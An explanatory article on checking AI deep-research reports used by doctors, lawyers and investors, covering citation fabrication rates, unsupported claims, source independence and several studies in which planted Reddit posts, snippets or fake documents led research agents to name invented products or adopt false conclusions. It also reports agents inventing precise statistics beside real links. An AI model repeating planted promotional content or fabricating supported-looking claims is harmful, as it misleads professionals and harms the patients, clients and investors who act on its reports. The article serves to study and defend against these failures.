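# Checking the sources and recommendations of AI research reports in medicine, law and finance

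## What an AI research report is and why someone has to check it

An AI research report is a document that an AI system writes after searching the web, with citations to the pages it used. The system, called a research agent, runs on a large language model, plans its own searches, reads many pages and writes up the results. Vendors call this "deep research", and OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer a version. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that these products can visit hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes.

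Unlike an ordinary chatbot, a research agent chooses its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific work, defines such an agent as one where "the system, not a human, selects the next action". The person who asked the question therefore has no part in choosing the sources. This is useful because nobody has time to read hundreds of pages, but it is also why someone has to check the report. A doctor, lawyer or investor who acts on it relies on sources that no colleague has read, and anyone who can get a page into the search results has some chance of influencing its recommendations.

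### Use in medicine, law and finance

Most surveys count every kind of AI, so their figures overstate the use of research agents. In medicine, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 39% of US physicians use AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. The survey ran in January and February 2026, and 1,342 physicians answered the question. Its headline figure of 81% is less strict because it includes both the 72% of physicians who use at least one AI tool and the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offers.

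The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common use, at 53% of users, or about a third of all attorneys surveyed. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), which surveyed more than 700 lawyers, gives a higher overall figure. Neither survey separates chatbots from agents. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* does, although the Institute's parent company sells AI tools to lawyers. It found that 80% of people in legal work who use generative AI use it for legal research, but only 16% of law firms use "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out a task of several steps without guidance at each step.

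In finance, the best recent figures are for private investors. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some (*Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 2026). Four in five of these less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. While 86% understood that they need to check the sources an AI refers to, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. These shares total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents held both views. Among professionals, Mercer, an investment consultancy, surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026 and found that 55% of the firms used AI in at least one investment process and another 27% were running pilots.

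### Three recommendations

Three invented cases, one from each profession, show the kind of thing a reviewer faces.

A family doctor asks a research agent what to offer a patient with recurring migraine who would rather not take another prescription drug. The agent's report goes through the usual options, then recommends one supplement by brand name and gives a daily dose and a link.

A litigator asks an AI for a report on whether her client can still bring a claim after missing a notice deadline in a contract. The report cites an appeal decision on nearly identical facts that settles the point in the client's favour.

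An investor asks an AI research tool how to profit from growth in cross-border payments. After several pages on large listed companies, the report points him to a cryptocurrency token he has never heard of.

Any of these could be good advice. Some supplements may work, courts sometimes decide the exact point at issue, and an obscure asset can be a sound investment. But good and bad recommendations look much the same in writing.

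### From question to report

Products differ in their construction, but Luo and colleagues reduce them to four stages: planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation.

In planning, the agent splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. For the migraine question, these might cover drug guidelines, non-drug treatments and trials of supplements. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which one model, the orchestrator, writes the queries and passes each one to "reader" models with a short note on what to look for. If the question is split poorly and no query concerns side effects, the report will probably have little on them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of systems of several cooperating models, which traced 44.2% of failures to misread tasks, faulty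 specifications and badly split tasks.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as needing only two tools. These are a search, which returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and snippets (the line or two of text under each result), and a fetch, which returns the text of one page. The agent alternates between the two until it stops. It may stop too soon, or work from the snippets and never open the pages. When Yu and colleagues ran a search agent on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, it stopped before collecting enough evidence in 20 of 100 tasks on one benchmark and in 75 of 100 on another. Websites can also block automated access, which accounted for 392 of the 1,162 faulty steps when they ran a different model, MiroThinker-30B, on a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The finished report may well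 not show that the agent was unable to open a page.

Retrieval is also the step that outsiders can most easily influence. The search engine ranks the pages, publishers decide what their pages contain, and the text goes directly into the material the model writes from. Luo and colleagues grade outsiders by their reach. Some can only publish their own pages. Others can edit pages that already rank well, such as forum threads and encyclopedia entries, and a few control a slot in the search results themselves, as advertisers do.

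The agent then plans its next searches based on what it has already read. Suppose the investor's agent finds an enthusiastic page about the token early on. Its next ten searches may all be about the token's technology and partners, with none about whether the token belongs in the comparison in the first place. By the time the agent starts writing, it has more material on the token than on companies a thousand times the size, and all of that material may be accurate.

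Evidence integration is the stage where the agent filters what it has fetched, removes duplicates, weighs the sources and resolves conflicts between them. According to Luo and colleagues, most systems leave the model to judge credibility. Rasheed and colleagues describe a problem that starts earlier, because many retrieval systems rank text by similarity of topic. That similarity doesn't show whether a passage supports a claim. A search on a supplement and migraine can return a trial that found a benefit, a trial that found none and a study of an unrelated mechanism, all ranked highly because they mention both terms. The model then has to tell them apart, and it may rely on whichever was retrieved first. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies the failures of such agents, with separate categories for failing to integrate information and failing to verify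 it.

The last step is writing the report. In the orchestrator design, every extracted passage has a tag computed from the web address of its source, and a writer model turns the tags into a bibliography. The tag ties the link to a page that the agent retrieved, but it cannot ensure that the sentence before the link matches the page. When the evidence is insufficient, a model may fill the gap with what it learned in training. Mismatches are common. In one audit that Rasheed and colleagues cite, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

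Yu and colleagues tried to measure how often a report gets through all these stages without an error. They ran two report-writing agents on 100 tasks each and had GPT-5 label the errors, excluding technical faults such as dead links. An agent running on GPT-5 completed 44 tasks without an error. Its most common error was departing from the user's instructions, which it did in 51 tasks. An agent running on Step-3.5-Flash completed only 13 without an error, and in 80 tasks it wrote text that the retrieved evidence did not support. These figures should be treated with some caution because GPT-5 was the only grader, one of the agents also ran on it, and newer models have since replaced it. The difference between the two agents is probably a more reliable finding. They made quite different kinds of errors, so experience with one product is a poor guide to where the errors will be in another.

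### What source review is

Source review means checking a finished report's citations and conclusions before anyone acts on them. The reviewer may be the doctor or lawyer who asked the question, or a colleague. Either way, the reviewer has only the report's text and links to work from.

Many systems also check the draft while the agent works, using a reviewer model that criticises it and tests whether its claims follow from the evidence. This model can draw on far more of the agent's working material than a human reader can. But Rasheed and colleagues explain that it often shares its evidence with the model that wrote the draft, so it tests whether the report is consistent with that evidence and misses faults in the evidence itself. If the litigator's agent never searched for later decisions that overrule her case, the reviewer model has none to compare with the draft.

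A human reviewer can run that search but usually cannot see the pages the agent read and didn't cite, the results it passed over or the sites that blocked it. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the real burden on a careful reader is working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the sources conflict. A full log of the run would help only in part, because such logs record queries and pages but not which passage supports which claim.

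They propose that developers store the link between each claim and its evidence, including any conflicts, and validate claims as the agent writes instead of after publication. There is a good argument for this, because the information exists at that moment and is hard to reconstruct later. But it depends on the vendors, and a clinician reading a report sees only what the vendor chose to show. Fuller records are scarce even among research systems that publish their code. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems for automated science and found that 83% had released code, while 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. The sample did not include commercial tools that write reports, and the share for them may be higher or lower.

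The length of the reports also makes them harder to check. Luo and colleagues point out that one corrupted conclusion can sit among dozens of correct citations. A lawyer who opens ten links and finds ten sound authorities has good reason to trust the report more overall, but she has learned very little about the eleventh, which may be the only one her argument depends on.

### Three causes of a wrong recommendation

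An AI research report may be wrong because the agent made a mistake, because it accurately repeated poor sources, or because somebody placed material on the web to influence it. Luo and colleagues treat an agent's unprovoked failures together with deliberate attacks, arguing that both do the same harm and that some defences work against both. That makes sense for someone designing an agent, but a reviewer has to keep the causes apart because a check that finds one can miss another.

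Opening the link exposes many of the agent's own mistakes. The doctor may find that the cited trial tested a different ingredient, or the right ingredient at a third of the dose. The litigator may find that her appeal decision doesn't exist, or that the court held the opposite. Omissions are harder to catch. If the report correctly describes one favourable trial but the agent missed three unfavourable ones, checking the links will reveal no error, and the reader will need a new search to find the others.

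A poor source can have a working link and contain the claim the report attributes to it. A supplement recommendation might come from a health blog whose author sincerely believes in the product because of a study with twenty patients. A case might come from a law firm's client note that was accurate when the firm published it but is out of date because a higher court has since reversed the decision. The reviewer has to judge whether the page is a fit basis for the claim, because comparing the report with the page won't reveal these problems.

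Planted material can pass both tests. The supplement's maker gains if the agent picks up its product pages, and the token's holders gain if others buy it. Their text may match the report's claim exactly and appear on a well-known site where the public can post. A second page that agrees is weak reassurance, since Luo and colleagues warn that agreement among sources on the open web does not establish truth, and five pages may all derive from one press release. The reviewer needs an independent source, meaning one that did not get its claim from the source it confirms, and needs to know who profits from the recommendation. The court case seems the least exposed of the three examples, because outsiders have less to gain from planting a precedent than from promoting a product, and the litigator's opponent will look up the decision anyway.

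The causes also combine. A blogger copies a claim from the manufacturer's website in good faith, and the agent then changes "may help some patients" to "reduces migraine frequency". A doctor who opens the link will spot the exaggeration. If she checks no further, she will correct the wording but still recommend the supplement, without learning that the claim came from its manufacturer.

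## Four separate questions about a citation

A citation points the reader to the evidence for a claim. A reviewer has to ask four separate questions about that evidence, because a citation can pass one and fail the next. Suppose the doctor's report claims that a branded supplement cuts monthly migraine days by a third.

- Existence: is the source real? The report may cite a journal article that nobody ever published. This is a fabricated citation.
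- Support: does the source state what the report attributes to it? The link may lead to a genuine trial of the supplement whose patients had tension headaches.
- Reliability: is the source a trustworthy basis for the claim? The manufacturer's website may give the one-third figure word for word and offer no data.
- Independence: did the source get its claim from somewhere other than the sources it appears to confirm? The report may cite a sound trial and, as confirmation, a careful review article that relies on the same trial.

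The later questions on this list take more work to answer. A reviewer can often check that a source exists with one click, but has to read the page to check that it supports the claim. Whether the source is reliable and independent depends on facts that the page may not contain, such as who paid for it and where its author found the figure. A claim can be true even if its citation fails a check, for example because the link is dead.

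### Existence

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems led to a page. Two were research agents, from Google and OpenAI, and eight were language models with a search function. The systems were answering a benchmark of 100 questions in Chinese and English on finance, science and technology.

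When an address failed to load, the researchers looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive held a copy, meaning the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it did not. They did not count pages that only blocked automated visitors, because nearly all of them opened in an ordinary browser.

| System | Addresses | Fabricated | Stale |
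|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research (agent) | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research (agent) | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
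| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents fabricate addresses more often than search models do, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the search models, so the finding is mainly about one product. Google's agent also gave more addresses per question than OpenAI's, 113 on average against 41. With 13.3% of its addresses fabricated, a typical report from Google's agent would contain about 15 fabricated addresses, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's.

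The stale column helps show where an agent's links came from. An agent that sometimes links to a page that has since disappeared probably retrieved its links from a real search index. The four GPT search models had no stale links, so they apparently invented every dead address they gave. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote some addresses without retrieving them, but could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

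They also describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds. That seems too confident, because the archive's coverage is incomplete and a real page it never copied counts as fabricated.

In a larger test, three newer models answered expert-written questions from 32 fields and cited 168,021 web addresses, of which 8.2% failed to load. The failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. GPT-5.1 cited more addresses per question than Gemini 2.5 Pro (46 versus 11), and a larger share of them failed to load (8.5% versus 4.2%).

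As a fairly simple remedy, Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that tries an address, consults the archive and labels the address live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They let the three models call it while answering 435 of the questions. The share of addresses that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. Between 10% and 20% of addresses stayed "unknown", mostly because websites blocked the check. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

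The program needs only the links, so a reviewer can run it on a finished report. However, it cannot check whether a linked page supports the sentence that cites it. If a model replaces a dead link with a live one, the new page exists but may not support the sentence.

Newer agents seem to invent fewer references. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven research agents on a narrow biochemistry task, with five runs each. The agents had to find up to 20 papers from before 2005 on how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle, and extract the measurements. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references. But the values they extracted were mostly wrong or missing. Accuracy was 39.9% for Opus 4.8, the highest reported, and 37.1% for GPT-5.5. Some of the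 shortfall may come from papers the agents never found, because even Opus 4.8 found only about half of the papers on the experts' list. The study covered one topic in one science, so these agents may still invent references elsewhere, but it shows that a real reference doesn't guarantee that the number cited to it is correct.

### Support

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC tested whether citations that look good support the claims they are attached to. For *Cited but Not Verified*, they had 14 models write cited reports on questions from two benchmarks. A program then split each report into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. Each pair of sentence and page went through three tests. Link Works checks whether the page loads. For the other two, a judge model decides whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence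 (Relevant Content) and whether it supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates (Fact Check).

Twelve of the 14 models had working links more than 94% of the time, and all eleven frontier models cited relevant pages more than 80% of the time. But the frontier models' Fact Check scores ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4. Only one of its 2,159 links failed and 94% of its cited pages were relevant, but only 48% of its claims passed. Newer models did not always score higher, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below its predecessor. The three open models scored between 24% and 51%, and in most attempts they did not produce a properly cited report.

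Fact Check gives zero when the page contradicts the claim or does not mention it, and also when the judge is unsure, so these scores are not rates of true and false claims. Some details of the method probably lower the scores further. If a citation stands at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The program also scores each citation separately, so a sentence that combines content from two pages can fail against both. For the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps two printed pages. Onweller and colleagues do not state whether the same limit applied to Fact Check. If it did, a figure that appears late in a long guideline or annual filing would count as unsupported.

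Other choices raise the scores, such as letting the judge pass a claim that is only "consistent" with the page, a looser standard than support. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Ding and colleagues note in their survey that even models trained to check claims against sources level off at around 80% on F1, a score that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

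The number of questions is uncertain too. The paper gives 130, but the shares of questions on which the models produced a cited report, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, cannot come from 130 questions. They would fit 30 or 120. With only 30 questions, small differences between models would mean little, but the gap between relevance and support is too wide for the small sample to explain.

### The effect of search depth

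Onweller and colleagues also tested two models with caps of between 2 and 150 tool calls, where one call is a single search or page fetch. The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% at every cap, but the cited pages supported the claims less often as the cap rose.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
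| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure is an average fall in score of about 42%, but this is the average of two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%, so the average describes neither model well.

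GPT-5.4's decline is also uneven. Its score fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and then 20 at the last step. The paper does not give the number of claims at each depth, and a report built on two calls probably contains few. The two starting scores could come from as few as 14 claims for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the samples were nearly that small, the size of the decline is quite uncertain, although the scores keep falling after the first step.

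Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, because a model that has to combine more passages has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but a longer search may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment measured the share of claims with support, so a deep search could still produce more supported claims in total. The fact that a model "searched 150 sources" is therefore no reason for a reviewer to check its report less carefully.

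### What "unsupported" can mean

When a cited page does not support the sentence, the model may have invented the content, or it may have found the evidence in another source and failed to cite that source. A reviewer cannot tell which happened by opening the link.

Newer models often seem to have evidence that they don't quote. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes from reference material. The quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully established only 37.1% of its claims. When a judge model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read but not quoted, the supported share rose to 85.1%. GPT-5.4 exceeded 92.5% on the same measure, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored poorly. These models worked from supplied references, so results on the open web may be worse. Still, a low support score can result from careless citing as well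 as from invented claims.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, together with the search results behind the answers. It found the same pattern in everyday use, with some claims resting on pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. Claims with no basis in any search result, which probably came from the model's memory, were often inaccurate.

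One reason may be how models attach citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved text. They found that whether the model adds a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the statement's source. A citation at the end of a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the sentence came from the cited passage.

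### Where the errors enter

In agents built from several cooperating models, a claim passes through many components before it reaches the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors to the component that introduced them. They studied three open-source systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions.

The method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations fail to support. A judge model compares the sentence with everything the last component received. If nothing there fully supports the sentence, the component hallucinated. If the support is there but arrived without a citation, the component relied on uncited input. The component may also have received cited evidence and dropped the citation, or kept only some of the citations the sentence needs. If it handled its input correctly, the method moves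 back to the component that supplied that input and repeats the comparison. On a sample of 50 sentences, the judge's labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began at the orchestrator, the component that assembles the final report. The figure was 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. These figures are partly a result of the method, which starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first fault it finds, so it doesn't count any earlier mistake behind that fault. Earlier components also made many errors. AI-Q's "researcher" components, which write notes from search results, made errors in 71% of sampled sentences, compared with only 4% for its extracts from single documents.

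About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit often cited a real source for a precise statistic it had invented. This is probably the most dangerous kind of mistake for a reviewer, because an exact number beside a working link looks like the result of careful reading.

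Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of fully supported claims from about 64.5% to just under 70%. The test used 50 questions and had standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the true gain may be smaller.

### An evidence link for every claim

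The proposal by Rasheed and colleagues to store the evidence behind each claim would make all this tracing easier. Each link would lead to a specific passage and carry a label for the relation, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a score for how strongly the passage supports the claim. They define four measures of how easy a report is to audit:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
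- Provenance soundness is the share of claim-and-source pairs in which the source really supports the claim, meaning that its score is above a set threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of real conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify one claim.

They illustrate these with a constructed example in which an agent draws three claims from four sources. In a conventional report, the reader can trace one of the three claims, so coverage is 0.33. One citation in four is sound, which scores 0.25, and the report mentions neither of the two contradictions in its sources, which scores 0. With explicit links, all three scores rise to 1. No real system produced these numbers, and in practice a judge model would have to supply the support scores, with the error rates already described.

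Such a link would take the litigator to the paragraph of the judgment that contains the holding, whereas an ordinary citation names only the case, so she would have much less to read. The link would not show whether a higher court has since reversed the decision. If one has, the passage may still fully support the claim, but it is a poor reason to believe it.

### Reliability

Ding and colleagues found that no current benchmark checks the claim, the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source together. DeepResearch Bench, for example, scores the quality of a report separately from the accuracy of its citations, and ReportBench compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones against the web. An agent could score well on both while citing pages that are too unreliable for doctors or investors to use.

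A planted page can therefore get full marks on all three tests in *Cited but Not Verified*. The supplement maker's website loads, covers the supplement and migraine, and gives the same one-third figure as the report. It might even score higher than an honest source. The findings in a trial report come with hedges and apply only to certain patients, so an agent that simplifies them can end up with a sentence the trial does not support. This is less likely with promotional copy, which is already simple.

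A source's reliability also depends on the claim it is cited for. The manufacturer's website is a good source for the capsule's ingredients and price, but a bad one for whether it works. In the larger test by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went to Reddit, against less than 1% for the other two models. Those links were live, and a Reddit thread may be decent evidence of what patients complain about, but it is weak evidence for a dose.

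*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap that Ding and colleagues describe. Its framework scores an answer against everything the agent retrieved, and one criterion is whether the answer weighs the authority and date of its sources. But this criterion applies only when the sources disagree. If two poor but independent sources agree, an answer that accurately reports their agreement gets the top score.

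### Independence

Zhao and colleagues directly test whether an answer's sources are independent. They group pages by "evidence root", the original source of a page's information, and require at least two separate roots behind a central claim. They applied this test to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by Tencent, where several of the researchers work. All 256 had already passed the service's own check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several addresses that shared a single root. Another 23 had no valid citation for the central claim, and four lacked a second supporting source.

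So an answer can be right and still offer much less evidence than it appears to. Some claims also don't need the required two roots. The text of a statute is enough to establish what the statute says, and a second website adds nothing. Independent confirmation matters much more for a claim that a supplement works or that a token will rise in price.

Journalists who need two sources for a story have long been required to count independent sources, not publications, because newspapers routinely reprint agency copy and press releases (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026). Research agents may be more easily swayed by repetition. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the tested agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. Ten reposts of one announcement about the investor's token could therefore help persuade the agent to recommend the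 token, and then appear in the report as ten citations in its favour.

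## How promotional material gets into a report

A company that wants research agents to recommend its product can tailor its web pages to AI systems, add text to pages that the public can edit, plant an instruction in the memory of a user's assistant, or buy an advertisement inside the AI product. A reviewer can usually open the web page behind a recommendation, and an advertisement should carry a label, but an instruction in an assistant's memory may leave no sign in the report.

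### A company's own pages

Generative engine optimization, which some marketers call answer engine optimization, is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or recommend it. The older practice of search engine optimization tries to move a page up the list of results. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* (2026) explains that the newer practice targets the material an AI system uses to compose its answer, so it can succeed even if nobody clicks on the page.

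Much of this is ordinary marketing. The maker of the migraine supplement might add trial figures, a reference list and a quote from a neurologist to its product page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in a model's answer. Honest authors use all of these too, so a reviewer cannot tell a promotional page from a good one by its style. The evidence that optimization works is rather thin, consisting largely of anecdotes and case studies from the marketers who sell it.

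One sign of promotional material in a report is a link to the company's own website. If the report cites a supplement's product page for the daily dose, a doctor can see at once that the company wrote it, but can't tell this from the link if the agent cites a blog that copied the page.

### Pages that the public can edit

A company can also put its message in user-generated content on sites it does not own, such as Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and YouTube comments. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026), moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum say that peptide and hormone therapy companies have been covertly posting there so that chatbots pick up their posts. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* (2026) reports the same complaint from Wikipedia editors. Moderators cannot see whether a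 chatbot has used the posts.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested how well such posts could work. They asked three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet subscription, choosing antivirus software and buying cryptocurrency. Most of the questions within a topic were rewordings of one to three basic questions.

The agents repeatedly retrieved a small number of editable pages. An outsider who changes one of these pages can therefore reach people who phrase a question in many different ways, without knowing which searches an agent will run. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and over half of it was on Reddit. STORM retrieved 163 of these pages for at least two questions on the same topic, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. One video comparing two vacuum cleaners appeared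 in OmniThink's results for all 11 questions on that subject.

STORM found 48 recurring pages on Comcast's internet service, but only three on cryptocurrency, two on muscle-building supplements and one on weight-loss supplements. The Comcast topic had the most questions, 33, so its pages had more chances to recur. Still, the gap is large, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate the results for weight loss.

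The researchers wrote a program that sat between the agent and the search engine. When the agent retrieved the editable page that came up most often for the topic, the program added about 13 words praising an invented product or company to the page's snippet. The researchers posted nothing on the live web.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
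| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product (all reports) | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named the invented product (only where the agent retrieved the altered page) | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The invented name thus appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports, and in 38% to 51% of those where the agent had retrieved the altered page. The paper's abstract obscures this difference by giving the higher range as a share of "the generated reports". It also describes that range as the rate of citing the planted text, when it is the rate of naming the product. The lower range measures how often a report on the topic would contain the name, and it rose to between 33% and 46% when the program altered three pages per topic.

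Even the lower range may be too high, because the test assumed that the snippet would include the added words. In practice, the search engine chooses the snippet and may leave out a comment far down a thread. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and the program added about 130 words at the end of the thread, typically less than 4% of everything the agent read. The invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, so the effect does not depend on snippets alone.

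Luo and colleagues call the result "citation laundering", because the citation that should let a reader check the claim lends it credibility instead. The reviewer will often find a link to a forum thread containing a comment that matches the report.

But the link can also point to the wrong place. In one published example, OmniThink's report on Mexican food in Austin opened with an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca. The two citations for its praise linked to the websites of two real restaurants, and the altered Reddit thread was only third in the list of sources. A reviewer who opened the two links would see that they did not support the claim, and might assume the citations were just careless. Moderators may also have deleted the comment before anyone checks. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long such posts stay up.

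### Cryptocurrency and supplements

Two of the topics are close to the cases of the investor and the doctor. The attack was weaker for cryptocurrency. Where the agent had retrieved the altered page, Co-STORM named the invented coin in 30% of reports, OmniThink in 22% and STORM in none, though these figures could come from as few as ten, nine and seven reports. The attack worked much better for an invented roadside assistance company, which the three systems named in 67%, 45% and 100% of reports respectively. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown coin. However, the coin in their published example was called BananaCoin, and the name may have lowered the coin's figures. Even so, one report discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum sensibly and then presented BananaCoin as an emerging option against inflation.

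The main experiment shows little about supplements, because the agents almost never retrieved the altered pages on that topic. After moderators reported real promotional campaigns, the researchers ran a separate test with 460 questions adapted from Reddit forums on supplements and peptides. Most of the questions were about substances that the US drug regulator has not approved. The researchers tested only Co-STORM, and the text they planted praised a nonexistent compound.

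The planted text reached the agent in 99 of the 460 runs, and 46 reports named the compound, which is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those where the agent received the text. The test counted any report that contained the name, though the paper describes these as recommendations. The 10% figure applies to people asking about poorly studied substances, and the rate for a doctor's question about migraine could well be lower.

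The published example shows how a report can make a planted claim look supported by attaching it to a statistic from elsewhere. Without the planted text, the report stated that 19% of users had found a certain drug less effective. With it, the report gave the same 19% and added that some of these users had switched to the invented compound and had better results. The planted comment contained no statistics. A reviewer who traced the 19% to its source could easily assume they had checked the whole sentence.

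### Applying the results to commercial products

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models may resist planted text better, but the study did not test any. Nor did it attack commercial products, since that would have meant posting false claims on the live web. (The researchers also tried blocking editable sites and detecting planted text automatically, and found no fix without drawbacks.)

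Two commercial agents, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, were given the same 176 questions. User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini also cited some sources repeatedly, including one YouTube video on cancelling Comcast's service 19 times.

Reports from OpenAI's agent seem much less exposed to this route, but the figure applies only to that product, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 often cited Reddit in the test by Rao and colleagues. Agents also use pages they do not cite, so a report with no forum links could still contain forum material.

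### When the agent reads the page

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, looked more closely at what agents do after finding a misleading document. They took 100 research tasks and invented a false conclusion for each, such as that a chemistry program had gained a feature that does not exist. A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, styled as research papers, news articles, blogs or forum posts, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low standing. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

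The researchers inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it only mentioned or rebutted it. A judge model classified the reports, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

When no document was planted, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion, which is unsurprising given how specific the inventions were. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. A single misleading page is therefore often enough to put a false conclusion in a report, if the agent finds it. The study did not measure how often a real promotional page would appear in an agent's search results, because the researchers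 placed the documents there.

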